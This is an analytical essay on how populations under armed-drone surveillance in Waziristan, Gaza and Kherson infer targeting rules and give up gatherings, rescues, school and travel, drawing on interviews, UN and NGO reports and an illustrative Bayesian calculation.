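# How populations adapt to and resist persistent automated surveillance and targeting

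## Armed drones over inhabited places, and how life beneath them has been studied

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft, usually controlled by a remote pilot, that can both watch an area and strike it. For most of the twentieth century, armed forces used uncrewed aircraft mainly for surveillance. The United States flew the first armed ones over Afghanistan in October 2001. Since then, people in Afghanistan, Yemen, north-west Pakistan, Gaza and southern Ukraine have lived beneath armed drones for months or years, and researchers, journalists and UN investigators have interviewed some of them about the experience. These interviews are the closest thing to a record of how a population behaves under almost constant surveillance by aircraft that can kill.

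### What an armed drone does

An armed drone can stay over a place and watch it, whereas a bomber flies to a target already chosen, drops its load and leaves. People living under drones are therefore watched nearly all the time, while strikes are rare. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a much-praised and much-criticised study of the US strikes in Pakistan by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, reports that the Predator, the first armed model, can fly for about twenty-four hours at up to 26,000 feet, carrying cameras and Hellfire missiles. In *Drones, spies, terrorists, and second-class citizenship in Pakistan*, the political scientist Christine Fair (2014) describes a mix of drones hovering there at different altitudes for hours and even days. She also cites pilots who told the journalist David Sanger that they would watch a man for days before a strike and see him play with his children.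 One said he felt "less like a pilot than a sniper".

Although these drones are called "unmanned", keeping one patrol of Reapers (the Predator's larger successor) in the air takes 171 people, according to Fair's figures: 43 in mission control, 59 to launch, recover and maintain the aircraft, 66 to process the intelligence, and three to look after other equipment.

Human Rights Watch investigated attacks in Kherson, a city and region in southern Ukraine, by a different class of drone. These were quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, many of them less than 40 centimetres across. An operator can fly one with a smartphone or hand controller from 5 to 25 kilometres away and follow a speeding car with it. Some quadcopters drop a grenade and return for another. Pilots steer small, cheap "first-person view" (FPV) drones through the camera feed, often straight into the target. A quadcopter carries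 far less explosive than a Hellfire missile, but it is cheap enough to use against a single cyclist. A Hellfire has a blast radius of 15 to 20 metres, and only a state with bases, satellites and a large staff can deliver one.

Machines do part of the work in both cases, and which part matters for any comparison with AI. Cameras and phone intercepts collect material automatically, and software then helps analysts fix locations and find patterns. In a US lawsuit, the firm Intelligent Integration Systems alleged that the CIA had accepted a hastily copied version of its location program, knowing that it could be wrong by up to 13 metres, nearly the blast radius of the missile. Target nomination systems, which Israel's army has used in Gaza, go further by scoring or listing people or places as possible targets for humans to act on. In Pakistan, though, officials decided on the targets, and Air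 Force officers flew the aircraft and fired. In Kherson, the operators watch a live picture, pick someone out and release the explosive themselves. Testimony from these two places is about remote human pilots with mechanical help, so it isn't direct evidence of how people would respond to a weapon that selected its own targets.

### Names, patterns and second strikes

In the US campaign, a personality strike is a strike on a person whose identity the attacker believes it knows. Operators are supposed to reach a high level of certainty first, using imagery, phone intercepts and informants. The CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command kept separate lists of names, which often overlapped. According to press accounts from 2012, President Obama gave the final approval.

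A signature strike targets unidentified people because their behaviour and associations match a pattern linked with militants. The US government has never published these patterns, and Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law could not establish what vetting, if any, the strikes went through. Fair dates the first signature strikes in Pakistan to 2008, under President Bush, and both she and the law schools describe a large expansion under Obama. Even after a strike, the attacker may not learn who the dead were. In March 2011, a strike at Datta Khel killed some 40 people at a jirga, a Pashtun assembly of elders that settles disputes, and US officials still disagreed afterwards about whom they had hit.

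A follow-up strike is a second strike on the same place soon after the first, and it can hit rescuers. The law schools found evidence that such strikes had hit rescuers in Pakistan, and they urged the US to end the practice. It is easier to document in Kherson. A woman from the village of Veletenske told UN investigators that in October 2024, as she lay bleeding after shelling, a drone hit the ambulance that had come for her. A second ambulance arrived, and another drone set it on fire with the driver inside.

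### The campaigns

The CIA had trouble identifying targets almost from the start. In February 2002 it fired on three men near Zhawar Kili in Afghanistan, in what seems to have been its first targeted killing by drone. Some reports suggest the agency mistook one of them for Osama bin Laden, partly because he was tall. A Pentagon spokeswoman called the target appropriate and added, "We do not know yet exactly who it was." Later reports described the three as local civilians collecting scrap metal. Drones kept flying in Afghanistan alongside other aircraft in an openly declared war, so the harm they caused there is hard to measure separately.

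The US drone campaign in Yemen began on 3 November 2002, when a drone reportedly flown from Djibouti killed six men in a vehicle, including a suspected planner of the USS Cole bombing. A UN special rapporteur called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". The US government did not publicly acknowledge military action against al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch until June 2012, and even then it kept the CIA's role in Yemen secret.

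Pakistan became the main theatre for drone strikes. The first strike there, in June 2004, killed the militant commander Nek Muhammad in South Waziristan, and the Pakistani army falsely claimed responsibility. Fair, drawing on the reporter Mark Mazzetti, attributes the false claim to a deal that let the CIA fly inside agreed "flight boxes" over the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), on the Afghan border, provided that it never admitted to doing so. Most of the strikes fell on one FATA district, North Waziristan. Fair counts nine strikes from 2004 to 2007, then 33 in 2008, 53 in 2009, 118 in 2010, 70 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. The 2010 peak was a little over two strikes a week, in an area where drones were overhead day and night.

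Nobody has a reliable count of the dead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that compiled press reports of each strike, estimated that strikes in Pakistan killed 2,562 to 3,325 people between June 2004 and September 2012, including 474 to 881 civilians. US officials gave far lower civilian figures, but anonymous officials disclosed that the government presumed every military-age man killed in a strike to be a combatant, which would lower its count of civilians.

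Israel has flown drones over Gaza for surveillance and strikes since the 2000s. The territory is small and crowded, and here too the harm drones cause is hard to separate from that of the wider bombing, especially in the war that began in October 2023.

Kherson is the newest case and in some ways the clearest. Russian forces took the city early in the 2022 invasion, lost it that November and withdrew across the Dnipro river, which has been the front line since. In July 2024 their drone operators began systematically attacking civilians on the Ukrainian side. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people from the affected area, 43 of them women, and on more than 300 videos, of which the investigators matched 124 to exact places. The drones' own cameras recorded much of this footage, and Russian Telegram channels posted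 it with music and threats. One channel announced that "any movement is a target". The Commission counted almost 150 civilian deaths by May 2025, along more than 100 kilometres of riverbank. It concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, and that their primary purpose was to spread terror.

The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine published its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) five months later, drawing on 226 further interviews, some of them for a separate inquiry into deportations. The area under attack now stretched over 300 kilometres across three regions, and local authorities had counted more than 200 people killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. The Commission had written in May that the attacks might amount to forcible transfer of population, and in October it found that they did, as part of a coordinated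 policy to drive civilians out. Russia did not answer the Commission's 35 written requests. The Commission could not reach a conclusion on Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians on the occupied side of the river, because it had no access there.

The figures for 2026 need some care because most cover all of Ukraine and every kind of weapon. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) puts the national toll from January to October at 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured, 63 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Short-range drones, the kind used to hunt people in Kherson, killed 68 and injured 380 across the country in October, or 19 per cent of that month's casualties. Long-range missiles and drones did much more harm, but they aren't used to hover over streets and target individual pedestrians.

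In Kherson region the monitors recorded 6 killed and 105 injured in October, fewer than in previous months. They think a temporary ceasefire around Oleshky may partly explain the drop; while it held, they documented no casualties there from attacks, only from mines. The truce had lapsed by 2 November, the date of Euronews' *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends, Kyiv says* (2026), so October is a poor guide to an ordinary month. *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the regional governor's count of as many as 6,500 drone strikes a week, with 140,000 residents still in place. In August 2024 the governor had counted about 3,300 in thirty days. The weekly figure is a peak, so comparing it with the earlier monthly total overstates the growth, which is still large.

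### Interviewing people from a closed district

Most of the detailed testimony about life under US drones comes from North Waziristan, which researchers could hardly enter. Pakistan's military kept foreigners and most Pakistanis from elsewhere out of FATA, and fighting made the roads dangerous. For *Living Under Drones*, teams from two university law clinics, where students do legal work under supervision, therefore brought witnesses out of the area to interview them.

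The nine-month project began in December 2011, when Reprieve, a British charity that campaigned against the strikes, asked the Stanford clinic to investigate. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law sent researchers to Pakistan twice, in February and March 2012 and in May, and they carried out more than 130 interviews, mostly in Islamabad and Peshawar. Many were with officials, doctors, aid workers, lawyers and journalists. The study centres on 69 people who had witnessed strikes or surveillance, survived a strike or lost a relative to one. The researchers reached most of these 69 through Reprieve's partner, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, a legal charity in Islamabad that represented drone victims, including nine of the 69. The two charities organised and paid for most of the interviewees' journeys, and a researcher from one of the charities sat in on some interviews.

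Those journeys took from eight hours to several days and passed through dozens of checkpoints. Interviewees were not paid. The interviews were semi-structured, lasted from half an hour to two hours and used a translator. All but one of the 69 were men, because women could seldom travel and custom kept outsiders from speaking to them. The one woman already lived outside FATA. The study's information about women's lives therefore comes mostly from husbands, sons, fathers and health workers. Some witnesses could not date a strike or place a village on a map. The researchers compared accounts with one another and with press reports, and they examined identity cards, medical records, photographs and missile fragments.

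Fair considers this poor social science. She first questions the study's independence, because an opponent of the drone programme asked for it and the clinics then let that opponent and its partner find the witnesses. She calls the result a convenience sample, made up of the people who were easiest to reach, with selection bias built in. Researchers who look for people harmed by strikes will find harm, but they won't learn how common it is. She adds that nobody on the team had the forensic training to tell drone damage from other damage, and that forged certificates are easy to buy in Pakistan. She also objects that the clinics blamed trauma and disrupted lives on drones alone, in a district where the Taliban were bombing markets and killing suspected collaborators while the Pakistani army fought them.

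I think the objection about causes is the hardest to answer, and the sampling objection is plainly right about any percentage or any claim about FATA as a whole. The point about forgery is weaker, since Fair does not identify a forged document among the clinics' evidence. She also overstates her case when she writes that the clinics never consider Pakistanis who saw drones as the lesser evil. They did not seek such people out, but they do say that some people in FATA support strikes that kill terrorists, and they explain why.

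Fair's counter-example is an Associated Press investigation. AP reporter Sebastian Abbot sent local journalists to the sites of ten of the deadliest strikes of the previous year and a half, where about 80 villagers told them that some 70 per cent of the dead had been militants. Excluding the Datta Khel strike, the share was nearly 90 per cent. The investigation shows that local reporters could reach the sites and interview residents. But these villagers, too, were speaking in a district where militants killed people for saying the wrong thing. The journalists were also there to count deaths, and did not ask villagers how they slept or whether they still went to funerals.

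Fair herself calls this kind of research critical, provided that people do it carefully. Interviews can establish that a behaviour occurs and what reasons people give for it. When a man says he no longer attends jirgas because a group of men might draw a missile, his account is good evidence that some people reason this way, however he was selected, but it does not show how many do. The evidence is stronger when witnesses found independently by other researchers, in another war, describe the same thing. Reluctance to approach the wounded is one such case, and the attackers' own videos from Kherson show drones going after ambulances.

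The interviews are weakest on people who did not travel to take part. Waziris whom the drones hardly troubled had little reason to spend a day or more on a dangerous road to say so. The political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed people from the district some years later and met many who favoured the strikes. Most women had no chance to make the journey.

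## How people work out what makes someone a target

People under an armed drone can often see or hear it, but they have to guess how its operators choose whom to kill, based on who dies. They act on these guesses, so a man who believes that drones strike gatherings will stay away from gatherings, whether or not he is right.

People in North Waziristan had little information about why someone had been targeted. The strikes were covert, and Fair notes that US officials generally could not acknowledge individual ones. Nobody told a dead man's neighbours why he had died or whether his death was a mistake. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US routinely apologised and paid compensation for civilian deaths, and neighbours could at least learn from an apology that the army had not meant to kill someone like the person killed. The US had no procedure for apologising or paying compensation in Pakistan.

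People can't easily work out from a single strike what made someone a target. On the evening of 15 June 2011, a drone killed five men in a car outside Miranshah, the district's main town. Researchers from Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law interviewed five people who had known some or all of the dead. They described a driver for the state water and power authority, a pharmacist, a teenager who worked in his shop, a student and a man who sold car parts. Anonymous Pakistani officials had told the press that the dead were militants. If the interviewees were right, the operators might have confused the car with another one, followed a passenger because of someone he had phoned, or found five men in a car at dusk suspicious. Each explanation suggests a different precaution, and a cautious person might take all of them.

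The law schools' interviewees had several theories about what made someone a target. Umar Ashraf thought drones usually attacked people "when they sit in gatherings". Sameer Rahman thought missiles were more likely to hit a house with guests. Safdar Dawar, who led the local journalists' union, worried that the man praying beside him or the car parked next to him might be the target, which he could neither know nor control. Many others believed informers marked targets with tracking chips.

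### The strike at Datta Khel

According to a more comforting theory, drones killed militants and spared people who worked with the government. In March 2011, about forty men in the town of Datta Khel trusted this theory enough to sit in the open with drones overhead.

They had come to a jirga about a local chromite mine. It was about as official as a meeting in the tribal areas could be. It included 35 maliks (government-appointed tribal leaders), government officials and khassadars, who are locally recruited police. The chairman, Malik Daud Khan, was the go-between for the government, the army and the district's other tribal leaders. The Pakistani commander in Waziristan, Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, later said the army had known about the meeting for ten days. Four men from a local Taliban group reportedly came too, because nobody could settle the dispute without them.

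The jirga lasted two days, according to Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction from witness statements and satellite images. On the first day a drone killed four or five people elsewhere near the town, but the jirga met again the next morning. Interviewees told the law schools that the men had felt "secure and insulated", because drones targeted "terrorists or those working against the government".

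The men were sitting in two circles, some twelve feet apart. At about 10.45 on 17 March, a missile hit one of the circles. Several more followed, and at least one struck the other circle. Ahmed Jan, a malik in the first circle, remembered a hissing sound and then waking up in a hospital in Peshawar. Everyone else in his circle was dead. A survivor from the second circle said that flying pieces of rock had killed many of the others.

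Most accounts put the death toll at about 42. The Associated Press obtained 42 names and identified four of the men as Taliban and the other 38 as civilians or tribal police. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths from air strikes, cites a leaked Pakistani government record that lists 41 dead, all feared to be local tribesmen. Forensic Architecture counts at least 43 civilians. But Taliban sources told a Pakistani newspaper that the strike had killed 26 people, 12 of them Taliban members, and US officials said the total was about half what villagers reported, based on the number of men visible in their surveillance video. A local farmer responded that there had been 42 caskets at the funeral.

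US officials insisted that they had killed only militants. "These people weren't gathering for a bake sale," one told the *New York Times*. "They were terrorists." Another described a large group of heavily armed men, some with clear connections to al-Qaeda, "all of whom acted in a manner consistent with A.Q.-linked militants". This is the language of a signature strike, and it is the closest anyone in Datta Khel came to being told what made someone a target. It does not specify what the men, who had sat in two circles and talked, had done that was consistent with militancy.

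The law schools' study puts four Taliban at the jirga and calls the dead "mostly civilians", so Fair is wrong to object that it presumes all the dead were innocent and never considers that militants attended. But she is right that outsiders may never know for certain who was there. She cites the reporter Mark Mazzetti, who found that some US officials thought the strike was a blunder and others thought it had hit a meeting of senior militants. The area also had a reputation for militancy, as the title of Long War Journal's *US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel* (2011) shows. Brigadier Dogar accepted that "one or two Taliban" might have attended and asked whether that justified killing 42 mostly innocent people.

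Official permission did not protect the jirga at Datta Khel, whether the CIA mistook it for a meeting of militants or struck because of the four Taliban. If the Taliban were the reason, meetings to settle any other dispute that needed their agreement would carry the same danger. Airwars records a third explanation, reportedly from a US official, that the strike was retaliation for Pakistan's imprisonment of Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had killed two men in Lahore and was freed the day before the strike. If that was the reason, the men could not have prevented the strike by acting differently at the meeting.

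Khalil Khan, whose father died in the strike, said everyone seemed to have concluded that "we cannot gather together in large numbers", and people became afraid to hold jirgas. Through almost seven years of strikes, people had believed that sanctioned meetings were exempt, but they stopped believing it after this one.

### How one strike can overturn a belief

A simple calculation shows why a single event can do this. The example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

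A man is considering whether to attend a sanctioned meeting. He is 95 per cent sure that such meetings are exempt, in which case the chance of a strike on any one of them is 1 in 100,000, to allow for accidents. He gives a 5 per cent chance to a worse theory, that drones can strike any gathering, in which case the chance is 1 in 200. To get his overall estimate, he multiplies the risk under each theory by his confidence in that theory and adds the results:

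0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.0000095 + 0.00025 = 0.0002595

That is about 1 in 3,900, and he goes. Then a drone strikes a sanctioned meeting. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells him to ask how much of that 0.0002595 came from each theory. The worse theory contributed 0.00025 of it, so his confidence in that theory should now be:

0.00025 ÷ 0.0002595 ≈ 0.963

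His confidence that sanctioned meetings are exempt has fallen from 95 per cent to under 4 per cent. He works out the risk of the next meeting as before, with the new weights:

0.037 × 0.00001 + 0.963 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0048

That is about 1 in 208, nearly nineteen times his earlier estimate. It rises so much because a strike on a sanctioned meeting is 500 times as likely under the worse theory as under the comforting one. Even a man who began 99.9 per cent sure of the exemption would raise his estimate from about 1 in 67,000 to about 1 in 600.

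Good news changes beliefs much more slowly. Even under the worse theory, 199 out of 200 meetings pass quietly, so a quiet meeting is only slight evidence against it. The man in the example would need to see about 1,240 quiet meetings in a row to be as confident as he was at the start, and he won't see any if everyone stops holding meetings.

The example includes only two theories, but real people consider more. A man who thought the strike might be a one-off blunder, or revenge for Davis, would raise his estimate by less. An official explanation could have given people in Datta Khel a reason to think this, if they had believed it. Instead, US officials insisted in their denial that the strike had hit the right people, which implied that they would do the same again.

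### A score in Gaza

People in Datta Khel were trying to guess what pattern of behaviour analysts found suspicious. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, whether someone became a target depended partly on a number that software calculated. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the army used a target nomination system called Lavender to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

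*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), by the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, explains how Lavender reportedly works. Israel holds a great deal of data on people in Gaza, including their phone locations, contacts, payments, movements and family ties. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and gives each resident a score from 1 to 100 based on how statistically similar their data is to the militants' data. The army then sets a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets. The scores depend heavily on the starting examples. Fortune (2024), summarising the investigation, reports that these included civil defence workers, which would make other people with similar jobs and contacts look more like militants.

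Abraham's sources said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held across all 37,000, the software wrongly marked some 3,700 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people and sent an alert when they entered their family homes, where the army often bombed them at night. Software reportedly scored people and did part of the tracking, while officers approved the strikes and military personnel carried them out.

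The army denies the central claim. In a statement quoted in The Washington Times (2024), it said that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the army doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

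Testimony about these systems has since grown, but little of it is independent. The film *NAZA* came out in September 2026 and, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026), uses conversations with 24 military and intelligence insiders. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe the film as showing that the killing of civilians was calculated. All 24 insiders are anonymous, and one of the film's two directors is the journalist behind the 2024 investigation. The IDF, Israel's army, replied that nobody could verify the insiders' identities or whether they had served. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports a longer rebuttal in which the IDF again denied letting AI select targets.

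The army acknowledges that Lavender exists and combines intelligence about individuals. The pace of the bombing is not in dispute either. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, which Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, compares with fewer than half as many in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It remains unsettled how much weight officers gave to a score and how long they usually spent checking it. The army and the insiders could both be telling the truth, because the army describes what its procedures require and the insiders describe what they did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, concludes that nobody can fully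 assess the claims without access to the systems.

If the insiders are right, people in Gaza had even less chance of working out the rule than people in Waziristan. A person's score could rise because of whom he phoned or who his relatives were. The army could lower the threshold overnight and make targets of thousands more people who had not changed their behaviour. Neighbours would see a bombed house, but not the phone records that had led to the strike. An officer who never had to ask why the software had picked a man could not have told him what to avoid. The insiders were on the attacking side, however, and their accounts describe the rule without showing what people in Gaza guessed about it.

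### An announced rule in Kherson

From mid-2024, Telegram channels with apparent links to the Russian military posted maps marking "red zones" in Kherson and warned that Russian forces would target any moving vehicle inside them. The zones included districts where many civilians still lived. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025), this was not a lawful warning, because driving through a marked district does not make a civilian a lawful target.

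The warning was also inaccurate, because anyone who took it literally and gave up driving was still in danger. Nastya, an ambulance medic from the suburb of Antonivka, started cycling because drones had damaged all her neighbours' cars, but found that "the drones are hunting cyclists as well". Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling to an appointment when a drone took off from a roof, followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition that injured her neck, leg and rib. Drones also attacked people on foot, on buses and in their homes.

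Looking like a civilian did not help much. Vitalii Poberezhnyi, who studied the attacks for the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, says in *The human safari* (2026) that drones attacked firefighters with unmistakable markings. He adds that Russian channels describe people in ordinary clothes as soldiers in disguise. Human operators in Kherson watched live video, so poor visibility or a misleading score can't explain their choice of targets.

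Residents therefore had good reason to conclude that any movement could draw an attack. They spent less time outdoors and followed local Telegram channels that reported drones nearby. Many left, and Antonivka's population fell from 4,570 in May 2024 to 2,300 by December. The danger was broad enough to justify avoidance on this scale.

### Why people avoid more than the rule covers

As in the Datta Khel example, the risk a person sees in any activity is the sum of the dangers under each rule he considers possible, weighted by how likely he thinks that rule is. If he knew the rule, he could avoid only what it covered. When the rule is secret, he has a reason to avoid anything that a plausible rule might cover, which is a much larger part of his life.

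People may change what they do because of a rule they think is probably false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man gives only a 5 per cent chance to the theory that drones strike houses with guests, and that under this theory each visit carries a risk of 1 in 200. He would then put the risk of a single visit at about 1 in 4,000. If he visits friends every week, his estimated chance of a strike within the year is more than 1 in 100. If he stays at home he loses an evening, but if he goes and the theory is right, he and his hosts could be killed, so he can reasonably give up the visits. He may still have to accept the same risk to buy food or go to work.

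The best evidence for this mechanism is the change at Datta Khel. While the men thought they knew what made someone a target, they met in the open for two days with drones overhead. After the strike proved them wrong, people feared gatherings of every kind. The account of the men's earlier confidence comes from interviews eleven months later with survivors and bereaved relatives, who had good reason to stress that the men had done nothing wrong. But the men's actions support that account, because they informed the army, sat outdoors in daylight and returned after a strike nearby.

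It is much harder to say how far people's caution exceeded the real rule, because the US never published its criteria. If analysts treated most gatherings of armed men as suspicious, people who avoided gatherings had guessed nearly right. Some people may also have stayed home out of fear or grief, without trying to work out the rule. Publishing the criteria would not have reassured people unless the rule was narrow and they saw the attackers follow it. In Kherson, the warnings were public, but drone operators attacked people the warnings did not cover.

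An attacker has an obvious reason to keep its targeting criteria secret, since militants who knew them could adjust their behavior to avoid being targeted. The uncertainty may keep militants away from meetings, but it also keeps away civilians, such as a pharmacist. A militant can lower his risk by leaving his group, while a pharmacist who never belonged to one can do so only by giving up ordinary activities.

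## What people stop doing: gatherings, school, work and travel

People in North Waziristan mostly described giving up activities that brought several people together. In Kherson and Nikopol, Ukrainian cities on the Dnipro, even a person alone in the street is in danger. People there go outdoors less, and a large part of the population has left. Human pilots flew the drones in all three places, with some automated help in choosing targets in Waziristan.

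### Evenings, funerals and the jirga

Faheem Qureshi was 14 when he lost an eye in a strike in January 2009. He told researchers from the Stanford and NYU law schools that he and his friends used to sit together in the village until one in the morning, but now everybody went straight home in the evening. Sadaullah Wazir, who lost both legs in another strike, said people were afraid to sit outside in groups of more than two. Sameer Rahman hardly ever had guests, and he kept his children away from any house that did.

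The interviews mention weddings only briefly, but at least four interviewees said that people now stayed away from funerals. People had reason to do so, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that deliberate strikes on funerals and mourners had hit more than 20 civilians between January 2009 and February 2012. Dawood Ishaq said people were reluctant to attend the funerals of people killed by drones, which makes sense if a dead militant's friends are likely to attend.

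The missiles also changed burials by destroying bodies. Muslims in the district normally wash and shroud a body, pray over it together and bury it quickly, but a Hellfire missile can leave nothing for the family to wash or even identify. Abdul Qayyum Khan, the father of the pharmacist who died in the car outside Miranshah, received a closed coffin and never saw his son's body.

People still gathered on some occasions. A Pakistani newspaper reported that thousands attended the funeral prayers after the January 2009 strikes. In June 2011, three months after the strike at Datta Khel, mourners held a rally before burying four of the men from the car, whose coffins they lined up across the main road. Fear may have grown by the 2012 interviews, or people may have thought some occasions worth the danger. Either way, the interviewees who said that people "don't go to funerals" probably meant that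 far fewer went.

The jirga was a greater loss. Noor Khan, whose father had chaired the one at Datta Khel, said that mothers and wives were now pleading with the men not to go. FATA lay outside the jurisdiction of Pakistan's ordinary courts, and jirgas handled much of what courts handle elsewhere. When two groups claimed the same mine or field, elders respected by both sides heard their arguments and worked out terms. If the elders stay at home, disputes like these go unsettled. The strike had also killed many of the men who knew how to settle them, and one of the bereaved sons said, "we lost an entire community of elders".

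If people across the district avoided jirgas after the strike, their absence did serious harm, including to those who would never have attended one. But the evidence comes from several interviewees, some of whom had lost their fathers at Datta Khel. The law schools give no count of jirgas before and after the strike, or of disputes left unsettled.

### Waiting before a rescue

Follow-up strikes make the minutes after an explosion especially dangerous, just when the wounded most need help. A neighbour who hears a missile land can't know whether another is coming. He may be killed if he goes at once, but someone he could have saved may bleed to death while he waits.

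Faheem said that people usually kept away from a strike site for half an hour, and he thought he would have died if he had not walked out of the rubble by himself. Dawood Ishaq put the wait at two or three hours. A health professional said one humanitarian organisation made its staff wait six hours. Noor Behram, a journalist who photographed strike sites, said villagers did not want many people to go in, so only three or four volunteers went, expecting they might die.

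Hayatullah Ayoub Khan was driving when a missile hit the road close to a car about 300 metres ahead of him. Unsure whether to help, he walked close enough to the wreck to see an arm moving. Someone inside shouted at him to leave because another missile would probably come. He turned back, and a second missile hit the car. Nearby villagers waited another twenty minutes before removing the bodies.

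People's hesitation to approach strike sites is the best documented change in Waziristan. Witnesses to different strikes describe it, and the Bureau's researchers independently confirmed 12 of 18 press reports of attacks on rescuers and mourners. How long people usually waited is less certain, and not everybody did. Nadeem Malik was at a mosque two kilometres from the car outside Miranshah when he heard the explosions, and he rushed to the site.

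In Kherson, emergency crews still answer calls, but they may come late and can't always finish their work. Mykola, a rescue worker, told Human Rights Watch that his team checks with the army for drones before setting out, but that one can still appear within five minutes of the team's arrival. He estimated that drones followed the team's vehicles on about half their trips. In October 2024 Nastya, the ambulance medic from Antonivka, put tourniquets on a man whose legs a mine had partly torn off. Drones and shellfire then prevented her from treating him further or evacuating him, so she had to ask the police or the army to fetch him.

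Crews can't always collect the dead either. After shelling killed a neighbour of Svitlana, a community leader, the body lay trapped under a wall. A mortuary worker told her to get it out and bring it to the main street herself.

### Trade and schooling in Waziristan

People went on working in Waziristan, but some jobs seem to have become harder to fill. One man had owned a car and used it to carry goods to and from the rest of Pakistan for 200 rupees a day. He said that because of the drones, nobody would now do it even for 500. If he was right, traders would have had to pay still more or do without deliveries, and either would have raised prices for everyone who bought goods from outside.

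However, the 200-rupee rate is undated, so inflation may account for part of the gap. The roads also had other dangers. A college student said that people had stopped coming to the bazaars and that trade with Afghanistan had suffered. A man who sold toys was barely getting by. These accounts don't show how much trade fell, and the law schools say the subject needs further research.

Some parents kept their children out of school because they saw a classroom as another gathering. One father did so after seeing the bodies of three children in the rubble of a strike. Another said his children feared they would all die "because they are congregating". The fear had some basis, because a strike on a religious school in Bajaur, another FATA district, killed more than 80 people in October 2006, reportedly including 69 children. Teachers were afraid too, and the college student said that in some places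 only the principal and a few others still turned up.

A strike could end a student's education through injury or poverty as well as fear. Waleed Shiraz was home on holiday from university when a strike disabled him and killed his father. He gave up his degree, and his two younger brothers stayed home because he could not afford their school fees and books.

Militants were meanwhile attacking schools. The law schools quote a Pakistani children's rights group, which reported that militants had blown up countless schools in FATA and the neighbouring province. The group blamed militant attacks and threats for a tenfold increase in dropout rates, and said girls' schools had suffered most. One interviewee, Shahbaz Kabir, said most children had to stop going to school after the drone attacks. He may have been right about the timing, but drones may have been only part of the cause. The interviews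 don't show whether children left because their parents feared drones or because their school had been destroyed.

### Daily life in Kherson and Nikopol

By early 2026 all of Kherson's schools taught only online, according to The Irish Times' *‘Human safari’*, a report by *New York Times* journalists. Basement rooms had replaced playgrounds and offered children dance and art classes, films, and sandboxes as a substitute for touching soil outdoors. Hospitals, a maternity ward, government offices and a theatre had also moved underground. Some daily life continued above ground. Tanya Leshchenko took her five-year-old daughter to day care, checking an online chat group for drone warnings before they walked to the bus stop.

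Nikopol is two miles across the river from Russian positions. CNN's *‘Only fools are not afraid’* (2026) reports that its schools and kindergartens have closed, and the post office and city buses routinely suspend service. People try not to stand at bus stops. In April 2026 a drone attack on a city bus killed four people. The head of a local charity said drone sightings had risen from two or three a day to about three an hour, which made it unsafe for people to queue outside for its hot meals.

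Rain makes small drones harder to fly, and residents of Kherson noticed fewer attacks on rainy days. Tokariuk (2025), in *A ‘human safari’*, describes people who stay indoors when the sky is clear and shelter under trees when they have to go out. Volodymyr Mikhin, who delivers food and clothing by car, listens for drones for 15 minutes before leaving home. He then drives fast from one tree to the next and stops under each to listen again.

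Reasonable caution by shopkeepers and bus drivers can put their customers in more danger. Drones began attacking grocery shops and delivery vans in Antonivka in June 2024, and by November the last grocery there had closed. The shopkeeper's daughter said the nearest supermarket was then seven kilometres away. Buses had also stopped serving much of the suburb, and people in one part of it had to walk at least three kilometres to catch one. Residents who wanted to spend less time outdoors now had to travel further for food. Some neighbours shared the risk by having one of them drive out every few days to shop for everybody.

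Outside help also became less dependable. In August 2024 a drone attack killed two volunteers who were bringing water to Antonivka. Suppliers suspended deliveries of medicine, food and equipment to the cancer hospital there, so the hospital sent its own two cars to collect them. Some of its staff went on long-term leave, and the director said those with children did not want to leave their children orphaned.

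Two years later, conditions in the city were worse. KP.UA's *Життя у прифронтовому Херсоні*, a Ukrainian news report from August 2026, describes streets almost empty after midday and people afraid to go out even for medicine. The city had been without electricity since 5 August, and not every shop could afford to run a generator. Villagers still brought produce to the market, though the roads were under fire and sellers often died on the way in or out. Only pensioners could receive humanitarian aid, so many of them were feeding their families.

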